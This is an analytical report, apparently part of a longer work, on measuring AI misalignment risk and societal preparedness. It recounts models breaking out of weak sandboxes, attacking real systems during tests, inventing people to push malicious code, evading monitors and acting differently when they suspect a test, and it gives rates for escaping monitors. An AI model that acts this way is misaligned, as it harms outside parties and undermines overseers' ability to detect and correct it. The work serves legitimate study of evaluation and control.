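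| Using credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | 39% (Mythos 5) | 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |

Anthropic also runs a broad automated audit. For Mythos Preview, it consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, some of which gave the model real computer tools. The model improved on nearly every measure of safety and alignment.

The trend hasn't been steady, however. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, about equal to Opus 4.8's, and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. Despite this mostly good result, Mythos 5 later broke the rules of a weak sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. A serious fault that appears in only one kind of situation can have little effect on the average result of a broad audit.

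The last step in the series, from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, is an improvement of only 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to mean much. Even if each model had faced 1,000 scenarios, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.8 points between two equally well-behaved models.

In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that outside testers now needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation. This was roughly a 40-fold improvement, though the testers still broke through every system's safeguards. The result shows how well companies protect their models from malicious users, but not what the models would do on their own initiative. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how easily a monitor can tell what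 their models are doing, and their newest models do worse on that measure than the previous ones.

### Why a rate is not a risk

A rate is only one of three numbers that determine how much harm to expect:

expected harm = rate × number of uses × severity

The rate is how often a use leads to an incident, and the severity is the average harm per incident. If the rate falls to a twelfth while use grows twelvefold, the number of incidents stays the same.

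The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is a factor of 12.6. For a sense of how quickly use might catch up, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, capacity grows 12.6-fold in about 20 months. The gain disappears sooner if each incident also does more harm:

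| Harm per incident, compared with Mythos 5 | Growth in use that cancels the lower rate | Time needed at 4.6-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12.6 times | 20 months |
| Twice as much | 6.3 times | 14 months |
| Five times as much | 2.5 times | 7 months |

Mythos 5.2 was released about five months after Mythos 5. Growth at Epoch's pace would have multiplied use by about 1.9 in that time, but the expected number of incidents would still have fallen by a factor of almost 7, provided that the models behave in ordinary use as they do in the test. Further growth in use would require further improvement to keep incidents from rising again. About two weeks of growth would cancel the much smaller improvement from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2.

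Epoch's figure is a rough guide to usage because it covers the whole industry, not just Anthropic's customers, and measures how many agents the chips could run, not how many are actually running. Epoch also expects the growth to slow. At threefold growth a year, the 20 months in the first row would become 28.

Severity is harder to estimate, but there are reasons to expect it to rise. METR (2026), an independent tester of AI systems, found Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". In a test of 1,829 known security flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent, according to Pogorelec. The same skill helps software companies repair their products and would help a misbehaving model do damage. People also give more capable models more freedom. In April, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and its riskiest, because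 staff used it more autonomously than any earlier model and its programming skill made it better at getting around restrictions.

An average can also hide the incidents that matter most. Suppose a model causes 100 incidents a year, of which 99 cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million. Training then eliminates 92 percent of the minor incidents but not the major one. The number of incidents falls from 100 to about 9, which would look like an elevenfold improvement in a test, but the expected cost falls by only 8 percent.

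Very rare failures may not show up in tests. If a model commits no catastrophic acts in 2,300 audit sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 770 (by a standard rule, the 95 percent upper limit is three divided by the number of trials). A million uses at that rate would produce about 1,300 such acts. Even a very low measured rate can add up. In September, Anthropic said that a model worked around a restriction in less than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, which would allow up to 100,000 cases in a billion responses, though most would presumably be harmless.

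Anthropic's method splits the rate at which a model causes harm into the probability that it attempts a harmful act and the probability that an attempt succeeds. Training mainly reduces the first, while monitoring and computer security reduce the second.

Nobody has reliable values for all these quantities, so the final rating is a judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews each of Anthropic's reports at length. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, but complains that such assessments are "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data and then decides how worried to be.

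### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Mythos 5 could break into computers by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards that usually block cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one of these runs, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026), the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to persuade the developers to accept it.

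AISI said that no harm resulted. It paused its most dangerous tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, after restricting internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

One innocent explanation is that the model took everything it met online to be part of the exercise. AISI tested this by replaying the scenario with changes (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). When the researchers told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful, so a quiz on ethics would have missed the problem.

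Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Attacks could have fallen because Anthropic had trained the models to behave better or because the models had become better at recognising a test.

Anthropic found four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for such cases. One covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The other covered about 481 million records of many kinds and found those three, a fourth that the company already knew about, and nothing else as serious.

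The measured rate of serious misconduct depends heavily on what the evaluator divides by. Serious misconduct occurred in 21 percent of AISI's runs, in about one in 47,000 records in Anthropic's narrower search, and in about one in 120 million in the wider one. The last figure is less reassuring than it sounds because most of those records gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. AISI's runs combined a hacking task, an open connection and no safeguards. To predict harm, an analyst would need to know how often customers will create similar situations.

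### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, in 96 percent of runs the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Suspicion matters if the model behaves differently because of it. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *s* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *u* its rate in the others. Then

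measured rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

In real use the model will usually have less reason for suspicion, so the number people want to know is *u*. A single measured rate can't reveal it. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, then *s* is zero and all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining runs. A measured rate of 3.1 percent would then imply the following:

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Rate in the other runs, if it never misbehaves when suspicious |
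|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is a worst case, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. The 96 percent comes from AISI's test and the 3.1 percent from Anthropic's, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may conclude that it isn't, or may behave the same way anyway. Still, the table shows that a measure that is robust when a model rarely suspects a test can become almost worthless when the model nearly always suspects one.

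Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate of misbehaviour. A model that believes it is in a game may do things it wouldn't do to real people, as a player might in a war game. And if a model suspects it is being tested everywhere, including when it works for a customer, its behaviour in tests is a fair guide to its behaviour in general. The measure fails only when the model can tell tests from real use and acts differently in them.

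Evaluators have several ways to correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They can make scenarios more realistic, for example by giving the model working software instead of a written description. They can read the model's written reasoning, although a model may suspect a test without saying so there. They can also look inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany suspicion. Anthropic looked for these patterns in its November audit and had an AI judge score each session from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the suspicion was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

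By that standard, awareness influenced Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of sessions, Opus 5.5 in 36 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 percent and Opus 5 in 32 percent. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because the influence could be as trivial as a remark that a customer's name looks invented, or it could be the only reason the model left a password alone.

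A more direct method is to weaken the internal patterns that accompany suspicion and run the same scenarios again. If the rate stays near 3 percent, suspicion probably wasn't what kept the model honest, but if it jumps to 20 percent, the original result was mostly an artefact of suspicion. However, interfering with a model's internal activity may change its behaviour for unrelated reasons. Evaluators can check for this by disturbing an irrelevant pattern by the same amount and seeing whether the rate also jumps.

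Finally, companies can examine what models do for real customers, where there is no test for the model to detect. But ordinary work contains few of the temptations that evaluators build into tests, and a model might behave well for months before it encounters one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

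### Less reasoning to read

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text has been one of the best sources of evidence about their intentions. If a model deletes a file, the text may show whether it misunderstood the request or was hiding a mistake. Companies therefore often have a second AI system read the first one's reasoning and actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

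Models now rely less on writing out their reasoning. AISI measured this with mathematics problems that a model had to solve without writing any steps, and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong student. Until recently, the hardest problems that models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. A model that can solve such problems without writing any steps could perhaps also plan a few dishonest steps without writing them down, though success at mathematics doesn't prove this.

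AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and the test didn't measure how often models would do it without being told. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was present.

This could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model deceives people in 10 percent of scenarios, and an auditor who reads its reasoning catches nine cases in ten. The measured rate is 9 percent. If the reasoning becomes less informative and the auditor catches only three cases in ten, the measured rate falls to 3 percent, although the model is as deceptive as before. The problem is worst for faults that depend on intentions, such as deception. The sandbox results are less affected, because using a forbidden password leaves a record whatever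 the model writes.

Another AISI experiment measured how well models evade detection. Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with 32 percent for an unnamed newer model and less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The earlier models would have done so in less than 15 percent even if they had never refused, so by this measure Mythos 5.2's frequent refusals didn't make up for its greater skill.

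*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned in May, based partly on 25 expert interviews, that oversight was likely to become harder. The December measurements supported this warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

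Monitoring still works in many cases. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to alter records of their own activity, but their written reasoning revealed these attempts. METR found no evidence that any model had successfully falsified its reasoning. However, AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

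### Is the training working, or are the tests failing?

The sandbox result offers the strongest case that training works. By the end of August, Anthropic had attributed the summer's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A company that knows which faults to correct should make progress on them, and the next models did much better on a test that exposes these faults.

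On the figures from two audits, rising evaluation awareness explains only a small part of that improvement. Suppose that models misbehave only when they don't suspect a test, and that how often they misbehave in those runs never changed. For awareness alone to bring the measured rate down from 39 to 3.1 percent, the share of runs without suspicion would have to shrink by a factor of 12.6. If that share started at 65 percent, as in the audit of Mythos 5.1, it would have to end at about 5 percent, but the audit of Mythos 5.2 put it at 57 percent.

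If AISI's 96 percent applied here, only 4 percent of runs would be free of suspicion, and suspicion alone could explain the whole fall. The two figures differ partly because AISI counted every run in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted only those in which suspicion affected a choice. Anthropic's definition suits the calculation better, which favours the view that training helped. But both figures come from other scenarios, so an evaluator would have to measure awareness in the sandbox test itself to be sure.

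Newer models could do better on safety tests without being safer, even if they aren't cunning enough to fool the tests. Once a company knows that a model misuses passwords in weak sandboxes, it can train the model on similar situations until the fault disappears from the test. The model may have learned to respect limits in general, or only to be careful in sandboxes that contain passwords. In the second case, the fault would return in a situation that nobody had trained for. Mythos 5 did well in an audit in June, a month before it attacked real people, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

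Both explanations could be partly true, and evaluators could estimate how much each contributes by comparing tests with ordinary use. If a twelvefold fall in a test comes with a similar fall in how often models exceed their permissions in ordinary use, the training has probably carried over. If the rate in ordinary use hardly changes, the test has become a poor guide to it. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01 percent is a start, but one upper limit can't show a trend. To show one, the company would have to count the same acts in the same way for every model and adjust for changes in the work customers give them. It should also choose acts that monitors can detect without reading a model's reasoning, because otherwise the count could fall only because models write less of their reasoning down.

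## Can a society's preparation for advanced AI be measured?

The same AI model can do much more harm in one country than in another. Suppose criminals use it to attack hospital computers. If the hospitals keep offline copies of their records and staff have practised working on paper, most patients will get their treatment on time. If not, some may die. Tests of the model can't detect this difference, because it depends on each country's institutions.

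Institutions also change slowly. Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* argues that the work should start now even if human-level AI is decades away, because powerful interests will resist and the world took decades to act seriously on climate change. It adds that nobody can confidently measure how far away such AI is. If AI lacked seven human abilities, for example, a breakthrough aimed at one might also supply several others, or might not supply even that one. A government can assess much of its own preparation without knowing when human-level AI will arrive.

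Writers have proposed many measures, which fall into three kinds. Inputs are resources such as money and staff. Activities are what people do with them, such as writing a safety plan. Outcomes are changes in how much harm occurs or how likely it is. The Singularity Institute could count its money and hours but could not measure their effect on safety, and societies have the same difficulty.

| Proposed measure | Kind | What it can miss |
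|---|---|---|
| Safety spending and staff compared with capability work | Input | Whether the research succeeds |
| Companies' published safeguards | Activity | Whether the safeguards work and companies keep to them |
| Laws in force | Activity | Whether anyone enforces them |
| Cooperation between states, such as treaties and joint tests | Activity | Whether it would survive a crisis |
| Recorded incidents | Outcome | Unreported harm, and disasters that haven't happened yet |
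| Ability to recover from harm | Outcome, if people test it | Harm that nobody can recover from |

### Money and people

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2 percent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. This is the best-known estimate of safety's share of AI research, but it is now old and leaves out work that companies don't publish.

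Companies reveal little about their safety staffing. In a 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked nine leading AI companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, so the figure may not reflect how many people do the research that matters most for superhuman AI.

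Money is just as hard to compare. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit foundation had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and making society resilient to AI. Without a breakdown, an analyst can't tell how much of this is for safety. Companies may also fail to follow through on their commitments. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team the following year.

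Even exact figures would be hard to interpret. If a company goes from 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capability researchers to 200 and 4,000, its safety staff doubles but their share falls from 9 to 5 percent. The falling share is a bad sign if each new capability creates new safety work, but the extra 100 people may matter more if safety depends on a few general discoveries. As AI systems take over more of the research, the computing power given to each kind of work becomes a better measure than the number of people.

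### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed attempt to compare companies' preparation is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. It covers nine companies and works as follows:

1. The institute's staff gather public evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and add the companies' answers to the survey.
2. Seven outside experts review the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign Encode.
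3. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.
4. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain. The average of the six domains is the company's overall score.

The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or half gave an A and the other half an F.

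The table gives the overall scores of the six companies that appear in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, from the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) to the July and December 2025 editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
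| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The average rose for a year and then slipped. The average of all the companies in each edition fell much further between the last two editions, from 1.56 to 1.27, partly because the institute added the French company Mistral, which came last with 0.33. Following the trend therefore requires comparing the same companies each time.

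Small changes in the scores mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July because its score fell by 0.03, and two experts had left the panel and one had joined since the previous edition. Z.ai's score nearly halved, then nearly doubled, then fell again within 19 months, though the company's practices probably didn't change that much. The institute also revised its indicators, which numbered 42 in the first edition and 37 in the latest.

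A company can also score poorly because it discloses little. xAI skipped the survey in 2026 after answering it in every earlier edition, and its score fell by almost half. Some of the drop probably reflects its conduct, since the experts criticised it over sexual images of minors that people had made with its chatbot. But the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to take official reports as truthful.

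Anthropic has had the highest score in every edition, and its grades by domain show where its improvement came from:

| Domain | Example of a current indicator | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Results on safety benchmarks | B- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | Measurable limits that trigger a response | D+ | B- |
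| Existential safety | A strategy for controlling superhuman AI | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | Protection for whistleblowers | C+ | B |
| Information sharing | Publishing the standing instructions given to a model | D+ | B+ |

Anthropic improved only in the domains that deal with documents, company rules and openness. Its grade for existential safety, the domain most relevant to the Singularity, is the same as in 2024. No other company did better in that domain in July, and six of the nine failed it.

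A safety framework's grade can rise even as its commitments weaken. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-, because the experts found the new version more detailed than any rival's. In the same period, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and said it would consider a pause depending on what competitors did. One expert thought this had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

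Only one of the nine indicators in the institute's current harms domain, the record of major incidents and how companies responded, is mainly about harm that people have suffered, although the institute describes this as the domain that covers demonstrated outcomes. Four others are benchmark results, which the institute calls "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", and many safety benchmarks mostly track capability. Other indicators concern protective measures such as watermarks.

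In the index's December 2025 edition, Russell wanted companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million, which he compared to the standard for nuclear reactors. This is much closer to an outcome, but no indicator in the index measures this risk, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

### How weights change the winner

The index averages grades across domains, so a company can offset a bad grade in one with a good grade in another. Two invented companies show how much this matters.

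| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Existential safety | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Average with equal weights | 2.47 | 2.30 |
| Average if existential safety counts for half | 2.10 | 2.30 |

Company A ranks above Company B if the three domains count equally, but below it if existential safety counts for half. The order changes when existential safety counts for about 41 percent and the other two domains split the rest evenly. In the real index, existential safety counts for a sixth, the same as information sharing.

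The order of two companies in the real scores is almost as sensitive to weighting. In July 2026, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87. Their letter grades differ only in governance, where Alibaba Cloud did better, so giving governance a little more weight would probably reverse their order.

No calculation can find the right weights, because they depend on which dangers people fear most and on how the domains work together. If a company has no way to control a superhuman system, publishing the system's instructions doesn't make up for that. A company's lowest grade may be more informative than its average for this danger, though an average is more reasonable for everyday harms such as leaks of private data.

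Choosing indicators also means deciding how much different things count. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and controllable. A company that rejects the ban loses credit for its opinion on policy, however well it protects the public.

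### Do the safeguards work?

Signing a safety pledge does not guarantee that a company will publish a plan or that the plan will protect people. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, all six companies in the first edition of the index signed a commitment to publish safety frameworks, but only three had published one by that December. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. By mid-2026, four of the leading companies had weakened theirs.

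More than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence published before December 2025. The report concludes that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. For instance, it had become harder to get harmful answers from a model, but users could sometimes still do so by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Developers could make failures rarer, but not rare enough for many high-stakes uses.

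Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. When a developer decides that a remaining risk is acceptable, others have no established procedure for checking that decision before release.

They recommend several layers of protection, so that one can stop what another lets through. But the number of layers is a poor measure of safety. If three safeguards each stop 90 percent of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past them all. If every attack that beats one safeguard also beats the other two, one in ten gets through. To measure how well a company is protected, a regulator would have to pay skilled people to attack the whole system and record how often they succeed.

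California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and several bills are still before the US Congress. Counting laws would not show how well they are enforced, because a strict law with no inspectors would count the same as one that a regulator enforces every week. Better evidence would include how many inspections took place, what faults inspectors found and how quickly companies corrected them.

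Cooperation between states is the hardest of these activities to judge in advance. Governments give up almost nothing by signing a declaration, and reviewing the evidence together, as they did for the *International AI Safety Report*, doesn't commit them to act on it. A government gives up more when it lets foreign inspectors into a data centre, so this is stronger evidence that it means to keep an agreement.

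### Why more incidents may be good or bad news

Incidents seem to measure outcomes directly. But a database contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so its total depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share recorded

Suppose AI use triples in a year, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and new reporting rules double the share of incidents that reach the database.

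| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Incidents per million uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 |

The database would show a threefold increase in incidents. If the incidents were equally serious, total harm would have risen by half and harm per use would have fallen by half. A newspaper could accurately report any one of these changes, and each would give readers a different impression.

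Public attention increases the number of reported incidents, much as a reporting rule does. After a famous lawsuit over a chatbot, journalists look for similar cases and families recognise that something similar happened to them. Some of the new reports may describe events from years earlier.

The data are also sparse. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail, but limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. Lewis Silkin's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a law firm's note on Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, mentions a more general shortage of the data needed to track AI's effects.

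Statisticians can partly correct for missing reports by comparing two lists. For example, one database might have 60 incidents from a given year and another 50, with 20 appearing in both. The second database contains a third of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there were about 150, although the two databases together list only 90. The estimate will be too low if both rely on the same newspapers, because they will miss the same events.

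An incident can also make later harm less likely. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). In October, a US government body called the Super Intelligence Force told one of its members to set up a system for reporting AI incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If that system prevents a worse attack, the July attack may have left the country safer. But people can learn the wrong lesson from a visible failure, for example by guarding against a repeat while neglecting a greater danger.

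A year without incidents does not prove safety, because the worst outcomes may occur without smaller incidents first. Incident counts are most useful for frequent, limited harms such as fraud, where this year's cases are a reasonable guide to next year's.

### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society's response will matter more than the date of superintelligence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned factories around many small motors, which took decades.

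Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They argue that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because a hospital or power company wants evidence before it hands over control. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it played a part in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

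If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an analyst should worry less about how intelligent the best model is and more about how much power people have given it. Society would also have time to notice problems and correct them. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and one failure could then affect everybody.

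People who expect a rapid transition reply that slow adoption may not matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI companies could automate their own research and go from ordinary systems to superhuman ones internally while the rest of the economy had barely changed. The group also doubts that adoption is slow, since many doctors and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. A report by Bengio and colleagues, whose contributors include Kapoor and Narayanan, found that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer.

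The number of users doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who mean deep dependence, not occasional use. The argument about automated research is stronger. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, which have strong reason to adopt their own tools quickly. Whether this leads to a sudden jump depends on how far research is held up by things AI can't speed up, such as experiments that need scarce computing power. A survey of how ordinary businesses use AI would not reveal such a jump early enough.

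The two camps published a joint article later in 2025 and agreed on more than the titles of their earlier papers suggest. Both want more transparency and auditing, think AI shouldn't control critical systems, and would regard a secret jump in capability as dangerous. Either side could therefore measure preparation by the share of power grids, hospitals and banks whose staff could run them for a week with their AI systems switched off.

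Resilience is measurable because people can practise for a disaster or study how they coped with a small one. Let *Q* be the share of normal service that an organisation provides at a given time. Its total loss from a disruption is then

loss = ∫ (1 − *Q*) d*t*

If a cyberattack cuts a hospital's service to 40 percent of normal and service recovers steadily over ten days, the hospital loses the equivalent of three full days of care (½ × 0.6 × 10). If a hospital with good backups falls only to 80 percent and recovers steadily in four days, it loses 0.4 days. A health ministry could run the same unannounced exercise every year and see whether the loss shrinks.

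AI companies can test their own ability to recover in the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Z.ai said it had all five listed emergency measures, including a live drill and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI cited its real withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. The real case is better evidence because it shows that the company could reverse a release when it had to. But the reversal was easy because the model did nothing to resist and the older version was still available. A drill for a system that had copied itself to other companies' computers would be much harder to design, and if such a system took control permanently, there would be no recovery to measure.

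## Can forecasts and symbolic clocks show whether risk is falling?

Nobody can rehearse a permanent loss of control over AI, so tracking that risk from year to year relies on judgement. Some organisations express their judgement as the time on a clock, and others ask forecasters for a probability.

### Who moves the Doomsday Clock?

Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. The Doomsday Clock appeared on its cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose that time without any calculation, because "it suited my eye", according to the *Bulletin*'s *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then moved the hands at his own discretion until he died in 1973. The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board now sets the time each January, after consulting a group of sponsors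 that includes eight Nobel laureates.

Midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by human technology. The board looks at figures such as the number of nuclear weapons and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but has no formula for turning them into a time. Rachel Bronson, then the *Bulletin*'s chief executive, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the setting is a judgement about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. In answers that Transcend reposted, the *Bulletin* says the Clock is "not a forecasting tool".

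In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), gives many reasons, including wars involving nuclear powers, the coming end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and worsening climate policy. AI is also on the list because armed forces are adopting it, it spreads false information, and it might help someone design a new pathogen.

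The clock's move forward means that a group of experts thought the world as a whole had become more dangerous. It doesn't show whether AI had. If AI became much safer in a year when two nuclear powers came close to war, the hands would probably still move forward.

The seconds don't measure probability either. The Clock stood at 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026). That is twelve times the current 85 seconds, but the board doesn't claim that catastrophe is now twelve times as likely.

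The Clock's hands also don't follow events closely. They moved in 1960 and not again until 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had ended. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the board did not move the hands because it had already taken the rising tension into account. It moved them in January 2023, largely because of the war.

### A clock for AI

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs a clock for AI alone. Its midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning a very capable AI system that acts without human oversight, could become dangerous to humanity. The clock has only ever moved forward:

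| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | First setting |
| December 2024 | 26 | AI agents, open-source models, closer ties between AI companies and the defence industry |
| September 2025 | 20 | AI weapons and more capable agents |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four major models in 25 days, widespread use of agents, military AI, weaker regulation in the United States |

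The IMD (2025) announcement called that September's four-minute jump, from 24 to 20, the largest so far.

IMD's *AI Safety Clock* draws on a dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Staff sort developments by sophistication (how well AI reasons), autonomy (how far it acts without people) and execution (how much it can do in the physical world). They also consider regulation and companies' safety policies, and combine these with expert opinion. The dashboard is private and IMD doesn't publish a formula, so an outsider can't check why the March developments moved the clock by two minutes rather than one or five.

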